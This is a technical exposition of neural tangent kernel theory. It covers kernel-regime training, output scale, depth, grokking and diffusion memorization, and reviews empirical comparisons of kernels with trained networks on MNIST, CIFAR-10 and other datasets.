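At initialization, the empirical kernel of a network of width n typically differs from the infinite kernel by an amount proportional to 1/√n. It can change much less than that during training. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* measured the change in ReLU networks with three hidden layers after about 131,000 steps on 128 MNIST images, and found that it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n as width increased. Ignoring constants, the kernel of a network of width 10,000 would start about 1% away from the infinite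 kernel and move by only about 0.01% during training. The empirical kernel at initialization therefore predicted the training of a particular network better than the infinite kernel did.

Jacot and colleagues compared networks of widths 500 and 10,000, with ten random initializations each. The kernel's average over the initializations was nearly the same at both widths, but individual kernels varied more at width 500. After 200 training steps, the kernels of the narrower networks had grown noticeably, while those of the wider ones had hardly changed. The infinite NTK can therefore give an inaccurate prediction because the network's kernel differed from it at initialization or because the network's kernel changed during training.

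### Solving the training equation

If the kernel is constant, the errors on the training set obey a linear equation. Let r be the list of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, and let Θ now stand for the table of kernel values among the training inputs. Then

dr/dt = −Θr

Because the table is symmetric, it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ. Each is a pattern of values over the training examples that Θ multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue λᵢ. Splitting the errors into these patterns turns one equation with many interacting variables into many independent equations, and each part of the error shrinks exponentially:

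r(t) = Σᵢ e^(−λᵢt)(vᵢ·r(0))vᵢ

Suppose two training points each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other. The kernel table is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], and its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying the table by these vectors scales them by 1.5 and 0.5 respectively, so the part of the error that the two points share decays at rate 1.5, and the part in which they differ decays at rate 0.5. At time 2, e^(−3), or about 5%, of the shared part remains, compared with e^(−1), or about 37%, of the difference.

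If the targets are 1 and 3 and both outputs start at zero, the outputs at time 2 are about 1.27 and 2.53. The first output has overshot its target because the average of the two outputs rises quickly toward 2, while the difference between them grows more slowly. The outputs eventually converge to 1 and 3.

The same solution gives predictions for new inputs. If every eigenvalue is positive, the network's output on x ends at

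f_∞(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X)]

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. The first term is the kernel regression prediction without noise. The term in brackets is what remains of the random initial function, and it averages to zero over initializations. For a new input whose similarity to each of the two training points is 0.75, the first term is 2, the average of the targets. Because the new input is equally close to both points, its prediction depends only on their shared part, and it has reached 1.90 by time 2. Training on to time 4 would halve the remaining error on the first training point, from 0.27 to 0.13, while moving this prediction by less than 0.1.

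### Which patterns the network learns first

Jacot and colleagues prove that the infinite-width NTK has only positive eigenvalues for distinct inputs of equal length if the network has at least one hidden layer and φ is not a polynomial. Each part of the error then shrinks at a positive rate, so the training error goes to zero for any targets, including random ones. The loss is a complicated function of the parameters, but squared error is a convex function of the outputs, and with a constant kernel the outputs move steadily toward its minimum.

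The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. A pattern's eigenvalue is large when similar inputs have similar values in it, because their contributions reinforce one another, and small when similar inputs have opposite values, because their contributions largely cancel. For two points with similarity s, the error they share shrinks at rate 1 + s, and the difference between their errors shrinks at rate 1 − s. At s = 0.99, the shared error falls to 37% of its initial value in about half a unit of time, while the difference takes 100 units. The network therefore learns smooth patterns first and fits abrupt differences between similar inputs much later. Random label errors tend to produce such differences, which is why Jacot and colleagues see this result as a reason to stop training early.

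Jacot et al. (2018) checked the predicted decay on 512 MNIST digits. The kernel's largest eigenvalue, 0.0457, belonged to a nearly constant pattern, and the second largest was 0.00108, so the second pattern should take about 42 times as long to learn. They chose targets that differed from the network's initial outputs only by this second pattern. The error should then shrink at a rate of 0.00108 without spreading into other patterns. They tried widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the widest network came closest to this prediction. Narrower networks learned faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

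### How the NTK differs from the NNGP kernel

The infinite NTK has a layer-by-layer formula that uses the NNGP kernel k_l:

Θ_l(x, x′) = k_l(x, x′) + σ_w²E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]Θ_{l−1}(x, x′)

The variables u and v are the same Gaussian variables as in the formula for k_l, and the recursion starts from Θ₀ = k₀. The first term comes from training the last layer, and the second comes from training all the layers before it.

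For the two inputs at right angles in a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, one hidden layer raises their NNGP similarity from 0 to 0.32. Their NTK value is also 0.32, because the second term is zero for this pair. Each input has an NTK value of 2 with itself, compared with 1 for the NNGP kernel. Dividing by these values gives the pair a relative similarity of 0.16 under the NTK and 0.32 under the NNGP kernel. After two hidden layers, the relative similarities are 0.23 and 0.49. The two kernels would therefore make different predictions from the same data.

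The NNGP kernel and the NTK also correspond to different training procedures. If gradient descent trains only the output weights, the tangent kernel is the NNGP kernel, and networks trained from many random initializations are samples from the exact Bayesian posterior. If it trains all the layers, the average prediction is kernel regression with the NTK. This average equals the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its prior kernel, but the spread of the predictions differs from that posterior's, because the initial random function has the NNGP kernel as its covariance while training corrects it using the NTK. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* concludes that the trained networks therefore generally do not represent the posterior of any probabilistic model. In its experiment with 100 tanh networks of width 8,192, the mean and spread of the outputs followed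 the NTK formulas and differed noticeably from the NNGP posterior.

### Predicting test error from the eigenvalues

The same reasoning extends from a training set to the distribution its data come from. The eigenvectors become eigenfunctions, which are patterns over all possible inputs, and the target function is a weighted sum of them. Several groups have derived equations that predict the average test error of kernel regression from the eigenvalues, these weights and the number of training examples. The error falls quickly if most of the target's weight is on eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Lavie and colleagues therefore describe generalization in this regime in terms of alignment between the target and the kernel's spectrum.

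Applying these equations to real images requires the eigenfunctions, which are hard to obtain. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) approximates them as if the images came from a Gaussian distribution. The eigenfunctions are then polynomials in the principal directions of the data, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance. For a Gaussian kernel of width s, a direction with variance γ has a factor of γ/s². A polynomial's eigenvalue is proportional to the product of its directions' factors, each raised to the same power as its direction. If two directions have factors of 0.1 and 0.01, a linear pattern along the first has a relative eigenvalue of 0.1. A quadratic pattern along the first (0.1 × 0.1) and a linear pattern along the second both have 0.01, so kernel regression needs a similar number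 of examples to learn either.

Karkada and colleagues tested the approximation on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. They measured the covariance of the pixels, used labeled examples to estimate the target's polynomial components, and predicted test error for different numbers of training examples. The predictions closely matched the measured errors for several kernels and targets. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the researchers also predicted how many examples kernel regression needs to reach a mean squared error of 0.5, including the constant factors that many theories omit. The approximation worked less well for narrow kernels and for simpler data such as MNIST and tables of measurements, whose distributions are less Gaussian.

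This tests the theory of kernel regression, which describes a trained network only if the network's kernel stays constant. Karkada and colleagues therefore also trained three-layer ReLU networks that did learn features. These networks learned the polynomials in the order that the eigenvalues predict, but the training time grew in proportion to 1/√λ, not the 1/λ expected with a constant kernel, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took only about 10 times as long to learn instead of 100 times.

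### Why diffusion models generalize before they memorize

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Its network learns to do this from training images with added noise. The function that minimizes the training loss exactly would only reproduce the training images, but these models first learn to generate new images and start copying much later. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains this order with the eigenvalues of the NTK.

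Training uses each image many times with different noise, so the kernel table contains a cluster of similar entries for each image. Urfin and colleagues analyze the table for a constant kernel, a fixed noise level and a fixed number of noisy copies per image, and find two groups of eigenvalues that matter for learning. The large ones correspond to broad features of the data and grow in proportion to the number of images, while the small ones correspond to differences between noisy copies of the same image and do not grow. Because the loss averages over the training set, the speed of learning depends on the eigenvalue divided by the size of the set. Doubling the number of images therefore doubles the time before memorization but does not change the time needed to learn the broad features.

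They tested this on small grayscale photographs of faces from the CelebA collection, using the infinite NTK of a convolutional network. Keeping only the largest eigenvalues approximates stopping training early. The number of eigenvalues needed to generate plausible faces hardly depended on the number of training images, but the number at which the model began to copy training images grew in proportion to the size of the training set. The theory predicts as many large eigenvalues as there are pixels, but they found as many as there were images. They suggest that the strong regularities of natural images are responsible for this difference.

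Urfin and colleagues also trained a finite network, a U-Net, on 256 of the faces in a setting where its kernel changed. The two groups of eigenvalues remained separate while the share of generated images that were copies rose from zero to 86%. With a penalty on large parameters strong enough to suppress the small eigenvalues, the network produced no copies in 10,000 steps, whereas about half of its images were copies without the penalty. When the kernel is constant, such a penalty acts on each eigenvalue in a known way. In the U-Net, it could also have limited memorization in other ways, so this result is weaker evidence for the explanation than the tests with the infinite kernel.

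## What keeps a network in the kernel regime, and what takes it out

In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, a network's tangent kernel stays almost constant while the network learns. Jacot and colleagues proved this for very wide networks of fixed depth, trained on a fixed dataset for a fixed time. Besides width, the output scale, depth, amount of data and length of training matter, and developers usually change several of these when they build a larger model.

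### How far each unit has to move

The network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = c Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x), where c is the output factor and the initial weights have typical size 1. If one hidden unit's weights change by δ, the output shifts by about cδ. Gradient descent moves all n units in directions that push the output the same way, so together they shift it by about ncδ. Changing the output by order 1 therefore requires each unit's weights to change by about 1/(nc).

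With c = 1/√n, the factor in the NTK parametrization, each unit moves by about 1/√n, and the network approaches the kernel regime as it widens. With c = 1/n, each unit has to move by an amount of order 1 at any width, and the infinite-width limit still learns features.

In the first case the kernel, as an average over the units, can change by at most about 1/√n, but it changes less because most of the first-order effects cancel. A hidden unit's direction of movement depends on the sign of its output weight, which is random. Two units with the same hidden weights and opposite output weights move in opposite directions, so their first-order effects on the kernel cancel. Across n random units, a fraction of about 1/√n remains, so the first-order change is about 1/√n × 1/√n, or 1/n. The second-order effects don't cancel, but they are also about 1/n if φ is smooth. This matches the rate that *Wide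 Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* measured.

### Output scale alone can produce the regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a network of any width can train in the kernel regime if its output is multiplied by a large enough number. They compared how fast two things change at the first gradient step: the loss, and the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the gradient changes much. For squared error, this happens when

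κ = (error) × (second derivative of the output) / (gradient of the output)²

is much smaller than 1, with each term measured by its overall size. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the second derivative by α and the squared gradient by α². As long as the initial error stays bounded, κ shrinks in proportion to 1/α.

A model with one parameter illustrates this. Let the output be α(w² − 1), let w start at 1, and let the target be 1. The output starts at zero and reaches the target when w² = 1 + 1/α. For α = 1, w moves from 1 to 1.41, and the slope of the output with respect to w changes by 41%. For α = 100, w moves only to 1.005 and the slope changes by 0.5%, so the output is almost exactly linear in w throughout training. κ is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100.

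The output has to start near zero, or the multiplier α would also inflate the initial error. Chizat and colleagues either subtracted the initial function or set up the hidden units in pairs whose outputs cancel. They proved that over a fixed training time, the distance the parameters move and the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearized version are then both of order 1/α. Large initial weights have the same effect as a large α. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, doubling every initial weight multiplies the output by four.

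Simon and colleagues reproduced one of the paper's experiments, varying only the multiplier between runs. They trained a "student" network with 200 hidden ReLU units to imitate a "teacher" network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. The student's output was (α/n) Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x). With α = 0.1, the student's weight vectors grew considerably and gathered around the directions of the teacher's three units. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved. For 200 units, the NTK parametrization corresponds to α = √200, or about 14, so the second network's multiplier was about twice the NTK value, while the first network's was a tenth of c = 1/n.

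In the original version, Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights of a 20-unit student, and both small and large weights brought training loss near zero. With 100-dimensional inputs, 50 student units and 1,000 training examples, however, test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it leveled off at the loss of the linearized model. In another comparison, test loss rose with the student's width under the factor 1/√n but stayed close to zero at large widths under 1/n.

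They also applied the multiplier to VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. As α rose from 1 to 10 million, accuracy dropped and then leveled off, and ReLU units increasingly responded to the same images after training as before it, a sign of linearization. A widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. Missing features explain only part of this gap. The lazy network reached only 61.0% on its own training images, because its linearized problem was so badly conditioned that gradient descent made little progress on parts of it. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks become lazy, but conclude that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

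### Depth relative to width

The standard theorem holds depth fixed while width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both vary in fully connected ReLU networks. They studied the kernel value of an input with itself, K, over random initializations. If K were the same for every draw, the average of K² would equal the square of the average of K. They proved that, up to constant factors, the ratio of these two quantities is

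exp(5d/n)

where d is the depth and n the width. For 10 layers of 1,000 units the exponential is 1.05, and for 100 layers of 100 units it is about 148. Doubling both depth and width leaves it unchanged, so a network can grow without limit and still have a kernel that depends heavily on the random seed.

The kernel's movement depends on the same ratio, d/n. For squared error and a batch of one example, the average relative change in K after the first step is proportional to (d²/(n·n₀)) exp(5d/n), where n₀ is the number of input coordinates. At fixed depth this shrinks like 1/n, as in the network with one hidden layer. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, the change doesn't shrink. The theorem covers only the first step. Because these networks are hard to train when d/n is large, Hanin and Nica conjectured that weak feature learning occurs when d/n is small but not zero.

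The scale of the initial weights also matters, because it affects whether gradients grow or shrink as they pass back through the layers. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) experimented with fully connected ReLU and sigmoid networks. They found that if gradients grow, the kernel of a deep enough network is random at initialization and changes significantly during training. If gradients shrink, the network stays in the kernel regime but quickly becomes untrainable as layers are added.

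### Infinite width first, then infinite depth

Taking the width to infinity before the depth removes the randomness, but Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau proved in *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime* that the infinite-width NTK then loses nearly all its information about the inputs as depth grows. For most choices of the initial variances, this happens exponentially fast. On the boundary where correlations between inputs change most slowly, the distance from the uninformative limit shrinks like log(L)/L for L layers. For ReLU networks and inputs of equal length, the limiting kernel, suitably rescaled, is 1 for an input with itself and ¼ for any two different inputs, however similar they are.

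Kernel regression with this limit can fit any training set, but it makes the same prediction for every new input, because each new input is equally similar to all the training examples. Leaving aside the random initial function, the prediction from m examples is the sum of their targets divided by m + 3. Two examples with targets 1 and 3 give a prediction of 0.8, and a large dataset gives almost exactly the average target.

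Hayou and colleagues compared kernel predictions with ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on CIFAR-10. With the initial variances on the boundary, a fully connected ReLU network reached about 48% accuracy in the kernel regime at both 3 and 30 layers, while SGD reached 55% and 56%. At 300 layers the kernel failed for every architecture they tried. SGD still reached 76% with a convolutional network and 58% with a fully connected tanh network, but only 30% with a fully connected ReLU network. The failure at 300 layers is therefore a property of the kernel limit, and real networks of the same depth can avoid it.

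St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, accept that the kernel converges to this form but dispute that its predictions must become trivial. They argue that the kernel converges slowly for similar inputs. For a pair with correlation ρ, the depth must be much larger than about 1/√(1 − ρ) before the value settles near ¼. That bound is 10 layers for a correlation of 0.99 and 100 layers for 0.9999. As a dataset grows, a new input is more likely to have a close neighbor in it, so the network can be deeper and still distinguish that pair from the rest of the data. Larger datasets also produce very small eigenvalues, which make fully trained predictions unstable, so they stop training early.

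This qualifies the result of Hayou and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because their theorem holds the data fixed as depth goes to infinity, while the later one limits how fast depth may grow with the amount of data. The later theorem shows only that predictions can differ between inputs and that their size grows no faster than the number of examples, which doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

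### Whether "lazy" is the right word

St-Arnaud and colleagues also object to the word "lazy", because small movements of many units can add up. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of a text dataset and measured how far the last hidden layer moved. At width 10,000, the largest change in any single unit averaged 0.096, while the Euclidean norm of the whole layer's change was 4.9. At width 30,000, these figures were 0.138 and 10.6. They also proved that the dot product between two inputs' hidden layers changes during training, and argued that this is a form of feature learning.

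The scaling argument predicts part of this. If n units each move by about 1/√n, the vector of their movements has a length of order 1, however large n is. The dot product between two hidden layers is a sum over n units, so its size is of order n. By the same reasoning, training changes it by an amount of order 1, which is a relative change of about 1/n. The kernel depends on the average over units, so the relative change is what matters for prediction, and it vanishes as n grows. The measurements are also an odd illustration of the limit, because the largest single-unit change rose with width when it should have fallen. The two networks may not have been close to the kernel regime.

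### Training time and grokking

A network can start in the kernel regime and leave it later. The best-known possible example is grokking, which researchers first reported in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic. The network fits its training examples early but does poorly on new ones, and its test performance improves sharply only much later, sometimes after a long plateau.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the early solution is roughly kernel regression with the initial NTK, and that the later improvement comes from feature learning. They built a case simple enough to analyze. The target is a quadratic function of one direction β in a D-dimensional input, y = ½(β·x)². The network has one hidden layer with its output weights fixed at 1:

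f(x) = (α/n) Σⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The multiplier α sets how lazy the network is, and ε sets how well the initial kernel suits the task. At initialization, the kernel's eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. With D = 100 and ε = 1, the quadratic eigenvalue is 50 times smaller. Kernel regression then needs on the order of D²/(2ε), or 5,000, examples to learn the target, whereas a network that learns the direction β can learn it from closer to 100. With a training set between these sizes, the network can generalize only by learning features.

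Training in this range went through two phases. The network first fitted the training data largely with linear functions, which its initial kernel is biased toward. The target has no linear part, and test loss rose. After one or two thousand passes through the data, the hidden weights began to align with β and test loss fell. Kumar and colleagues could track these changes directly because the test loss in their model splits exactly into an error in overall scale, an error in alignment and a leftover linear part.

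Changing α or ε changed the delay as their account predicts. Larger values of α lengthened it, and a small enough α removed it, because the network then learned features from the start. A smaller ε made the initial kernel worse for the task and lengthened the delay, but it also lowered the final test loss, apparently because the network had to learn better features. Dataset size also mattered. With too few examples the network never generalized, and with many the training and test losses fell together.

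In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues used the same network but varied the labels, taking eigenvectors of the initial kernel as targets for random Gaussian inputs. With the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, test loss fell immediately. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized from the available data.

Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters, and to the resulting fall in their overall size. As a counterexample, Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while the overall size of its weights increased. They then took three settings from earlier work: MNIST images, a student network imitating a teacher, and a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) learning modular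 addition. In all three, adjusting α alone could remove the delay. For MNIST and the student, they did this without changing the initial size of the weights, which earlier work had used to induce grokking. In their account, large initial weights matter because they make a network lazy.

These interventions are good evidence that output scale controls the delay in small networks. The evidence that feature learning is the mechanism is strongest in the quadratic example, where Kumar and colleagues tracked the features directly. The transformer was trained with an adaptive optimizer, and they acknowledge that grokking with such optimizers is poorly understood. They also don't predict how long the transition takes.

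Later work has developed the same account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes training as a fast phase that approaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift to the rich one. It finds that the transition tends to come later and be less sharp without weight decay, probably because the data barely change the parameters once the training error is close to zero, while weight decay keeps moving them. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simplified linear models first, treats grokking as a case of poor initialization, and its remedies include smaller initial weights, a smaller output scale and larger targets. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

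Grokking shows why it matters when the kernel approximation is checked. The linearized model may match a network well when the training loss first becomes small, yet give the wrong test error for the network at the end of training.

### Why a larger model is not automatically nearer the limit

Width brings a network closer to the kernel regime, but developers increase the data along with the model. The number of parameters in a network's hidden layers grows roughly as depth times width squared, so doubling both depth and width gives about eight times as many parameters. If the developer keeps the number of training tokens per parameter constant, the larger model also trains on about eight times as many tokens, or four times as many per unit of width. By this measure, the larger model is farther from a limit that holds the data fixed. Simon and colleagues suggest that theories of how large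 models scale probably need a joint limit, in which data and model size grow together at a fixed ratio.

Longer training also counteracts the effect of width. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between a network and its linearized version by a quantity proportional to K²/α, where K is roughly the number of steps. In the NTK parametrization, α corresponds to √n, where n is the width, so doubling the number of steps would require sixteen times the width to keep the same guarantee. The true gap may be much smaller than the bound, but over long training runs the bound soon becomes too large to guarantee anything.

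OLMo 2 7B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how these quantities compare in practice. Its published configuration has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and about 7 billion parameters, and it was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Its depth is less than 1% of its width, and exp(5d/n) is only 1.04. Each layer contains several successive matrix multiplications, and counting four per layer raises the figure to 1.17. This is only a rough guide, because Hanin and Nica's theorem doesn't cover transformers, which have shortcut connections and normalization, but depth doesn't look like the main obstacle.

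The amount of data departs much further from the theory's assumptions. OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which is nearly a billion for every unit of width and more than 500 for every parameter. The proof that a wide network follows its linearized version throughout training requires the kernel matrix on the training set to have only positive eigenvalues. That matrix cannot have more positive eigenvalues than the network has parameters. With one output per token, OLMo 2's matrix would have 4 trillion eigenvalues, of which at most 7 billion, or under 0.2%, could be positive.

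Other conditions of that proof fail too. OLMo 2 was trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error, and with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer with weight decay, instead of plain gradient descent. A large learning rate alone can change the kernel. The proof also depends on how the output and the learning rate scale with width. Under the maximal update parametrization (μP), which some developers use to choose this scaling, every layer keeps learning features however wide the network becomes.

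A model such as OLMo 2 fails the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it trains in the kernel regime, but it might still do so. Chizat and colleagues showed that even a network with too few parameters to fit its data can train lazily if its output scale is large enough, although it may then stop at a poor local minimum. Determining whether a particular model trains in the kernel regime requires measuring how much its kernel changes during training.

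## Kernels compared with trained networks as tasks get harder

Kernel regression is nearly as accurate as a trained network on handwritten digits. A well-trained network usually does better on color photographs, and in the most careful comparison its advantage grew with the amount of training data.

To compare kernels with trained networks, some researchers compute an architecture's infinite-width NTK or NNGP kernel and solve the regression exactly. Others train a linearized version of a finite network, which is equivalent to using its empirical NTK at initialization. The empirical kernel usually predicts less well than the infinite-width one, so part of the gap between the linearized network and the normally trained one comes from noise in the finite network's kernel.

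### From digits to photographs

In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) trained two well-known convolutional networks and their linearized versions. They trained LeNet, which has about 60,000 parameters, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and AlexNet, which has about 60 million, on ImageNet photographs of ten classes of snake. They then repeated the comparison with every layer made wider, up to the limit of their GPU's memory.

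| Network and task | Trained network (%) | Linearized (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider, MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| AlexNet, snakes | 53.8 | 35.2 | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider, snakes | 57.0 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 1.4 |

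At standard width, the linearized LeNet did little better on MNIST than logistic regression on the raw pixels, which gets about 92% accuracy. Making the network 60 times wider almost closed the gap between the linearized network and the ordinary trained one. On photographs, a gap of 13 to 18 points remained even in the widest networks.

For the widened networks, this gap grows from 0.5 points on MNIST to 17.8 on the snakes, but the ratio of the two error rates falls from 1.8 to 1.4, so whether the gap grows with difficulty depends on the measure. The architecture and the amount of widening also differ between tasks. Each result comes from a single run, and with only 500 test images of snakes, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. An 18-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the difference between gaps of 18.6 and 17.8 points.

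The linearized models also often failed to fit their training data. At standard width, linearized AlexNet labeled only 54.7% of its training images correctly, and linearized LeNet only 42.9% on CIFAR-10. Fitting ten outputs for 50,000 images means solving 500,000 equations, but LeNet has only 60,000 unknowns. AlexNet has far more unknowns than its 130,000 equations, but Samarin and colleagues found that many of the equations nearly duplicate one another, which makes gradient descent very slow in some directions. Chizat and colleagues had run into the same problem with VGG-11. Raising the learning rate of the linearized AlexNet tenfold cut its gap at standard width from about 25 points to 18 or 19. Some of the remaining gap may therefore be due to poor optimization rather than fixed features.

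### Infinite convolutional kernels on CIFAR-10

Kernel regression with an infinite-width kernel avoids this problem because it solves the equations directly, but the kernel itself is hard to compute. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient exact method for computing the NTK of convolutional networks, including those with pooling.

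To compare two images, their method computes a table of similarities between positions in one image and positions in the other. At each layer it applies the same Gaussian formulas as for a fully connected network, then sums over the small neighborhoods that a convolutional filter covers. In a network without pooling, only the entries that compare the same position in both images affect the result. With global average pooling, which averages the last hidden layer over the whole image, every entry affects the result, so a dog on the left of one photograph can match a dog on the right of another. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 positions, so with pooling each pair of images needs a table of about a million entries.

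Arora and colleagues compared these kernels with networks of 1,024 channels per layer on CIFAR-10. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks without weight decay or batch normalization, and left out data augmentation to save computation. Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate than the network at 3, 4 and 6 layers (66.0% against 64.1% at 6 layers). The network improved with depth and reached 75.6% at 21 layers, while the kernel fell to 64.1%. With pooling, the kernel was ahead only at 3 layers. Its best accuracy was 77.4%, at 11 layers, where the network reached 82.9%.

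The two differ most in how they respond to depth. Going from 3 layers to 21 raised the accuracy of the network without pooling by more than 15 points but did not improve its kernel. The paper concludes that finite width must have benefits that the kernel theory misses, although it also notes that 77% was about 10 points better than the best earlier result for a fixed Gaussian process kernel.

A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, tested which training practices produce the difference. They began with plain training, which uses a small constant learning rate, squared error and no weight decay, and then added other practices singly and in combination. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for three architectures in the NTK parametrization. "Tuned" training combines weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping, and "augmented"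 data includes mirrored and shifted copies of the images.

| Architecture | Plain network (%) | Infinite NTK (%) | Tuned network, augmented data (%) | Best kernel, augmented data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.3 | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 66.8 | 85.6 | 73.2 |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.6 | 77.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 |

The kernel outperforms the network for two of the three architectures under plain training, but the network does better for all three when trained with the practices that engineers actually use. A comparison that reports only one setting can therefore favor either method, depending on the setting.

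Much of the kernel's early lead over fully connected networks came from averaging over random initializations, which a single trained network cannot do. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks, accuracy rose to about 58%, level with the kernel. Pooled convolutional networks were already ahead of the kernel, and averaging increased their lead.

Weight decay and large learning rates helped the networks by moving them out of the kernel regime. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, while the corresponding penalty in NTK regression pulls them towards their initial values. A learning rate above the stability limit of the linearized model pushes the network away from its starting region, which changes the kernel. For the convolutional network without pooling, weight decay alone gave 61.3% accuracy, and weight decay with early stopping gave 75.9%, well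 above both kernels.

Lee and colleagues also found a likely reason for this jump. Without pooling, a convolutional network's weight sharing has no effect on its infinite-width predictions, so the network gains this architecture's main advantage for images only when it leaves the kernel regime. When they shifted the test images by a few pixels, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrower convolutional network trained with weight decay, which was outside the kernel regime, lost accuracy much more slowly.

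The NNGP kernel usually did at least as well as the NTK, so in the kernel limit, training the hidden layers usually brought no gain over training the last layer alone. This counts against the idea that the NTK describes the benefit of training every layer.

Better kernels have since narrowed the difference on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues raised their pooled NTK from 77.0% to 83.2% with an adjusted form of whitening, a preprocessing step that evens out the variance of the pixels in different directions. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89%, matching AlexNet, with an NNGP kernel that used mirrored images and pooling over small neighborhoods. Lee and colleagues cite another kernel at 89.8%, though it corresponds to no finite network and its designers tuned it on the test set. These results are evidence that fixed kernels can classify small photographs well, but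 weaker evidence that a trained network behaves like its own kernel, which is what the NTK theory claims.

### How fast the error falls with more data

An accuracy gap at one dataset size doesn't show whether more data would close it, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared data-scaling exponents in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. If test error is proportional to n^(−β) for n training examples, the exponent is β, and halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

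Their main task was telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of images that a generative model produced to resemble CIFAR-10. They needed hundreds of thousands of examples to measure an exponent, and using only two classes kept the kernel computations manageable. The network had four convolutional layers with pooling and one output layer. Its first layer had 64 channels (the "width"), and each later convolutional layer had twice as many as the one before.

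They compared this network with its empirical NTK at initialization and with its infinite NTK. To make the comparison fair, they used the NTK parametrization and trained all three models on squared error by stochastic gradient descent with the same momentum, batch size and learning rate. They stopped training each model at its best test error. The learning rate was low enough for the kernel models to converge, so all three should make the same predictions at infinite width. Any difference between them comes from the network's finite width.

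| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to quarter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times | 1,800 times |
| Infinite NTK | 0.213 | 26 times | 670 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times | 91 times |

To halve its error, the infinite kernel needs 2.7 times the increase in data that the network needs. The network's advantage compounds, so halving the error twice takes the kernel more than 7 times the network's increase.

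These multiples hold only while the error follows a pure power law. The network's test error fell from 15.0% with 500 examples to 8.1% with 4,000 and 6.6% with 8,000, so the first halving did take about ten times as much data. But halving the 9.7% error reached with 2,000 examples took roughly 18 times as much. Vyas and colleagues allowed for such flattening by fitting a curve with a floor, below which a given model's error cannot fall. The exponents describe how steep each curve would be without its floor, and they depend somewhat on how well the fit separates the steepness from the floor.

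The ranking stayed the same under many changes. The network's exponent remained between 0.29 and 0.31 with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum, and without early stopping. On a second task, classifying photographed house numbers from the SVHN dataset as odd or even, the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite NTK and 0.19 for the empirical one. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion to the linearized model did not reproduce the network's scaling, which counts against theories in which the NTK changes but its higher-order counterparts stay fixed.

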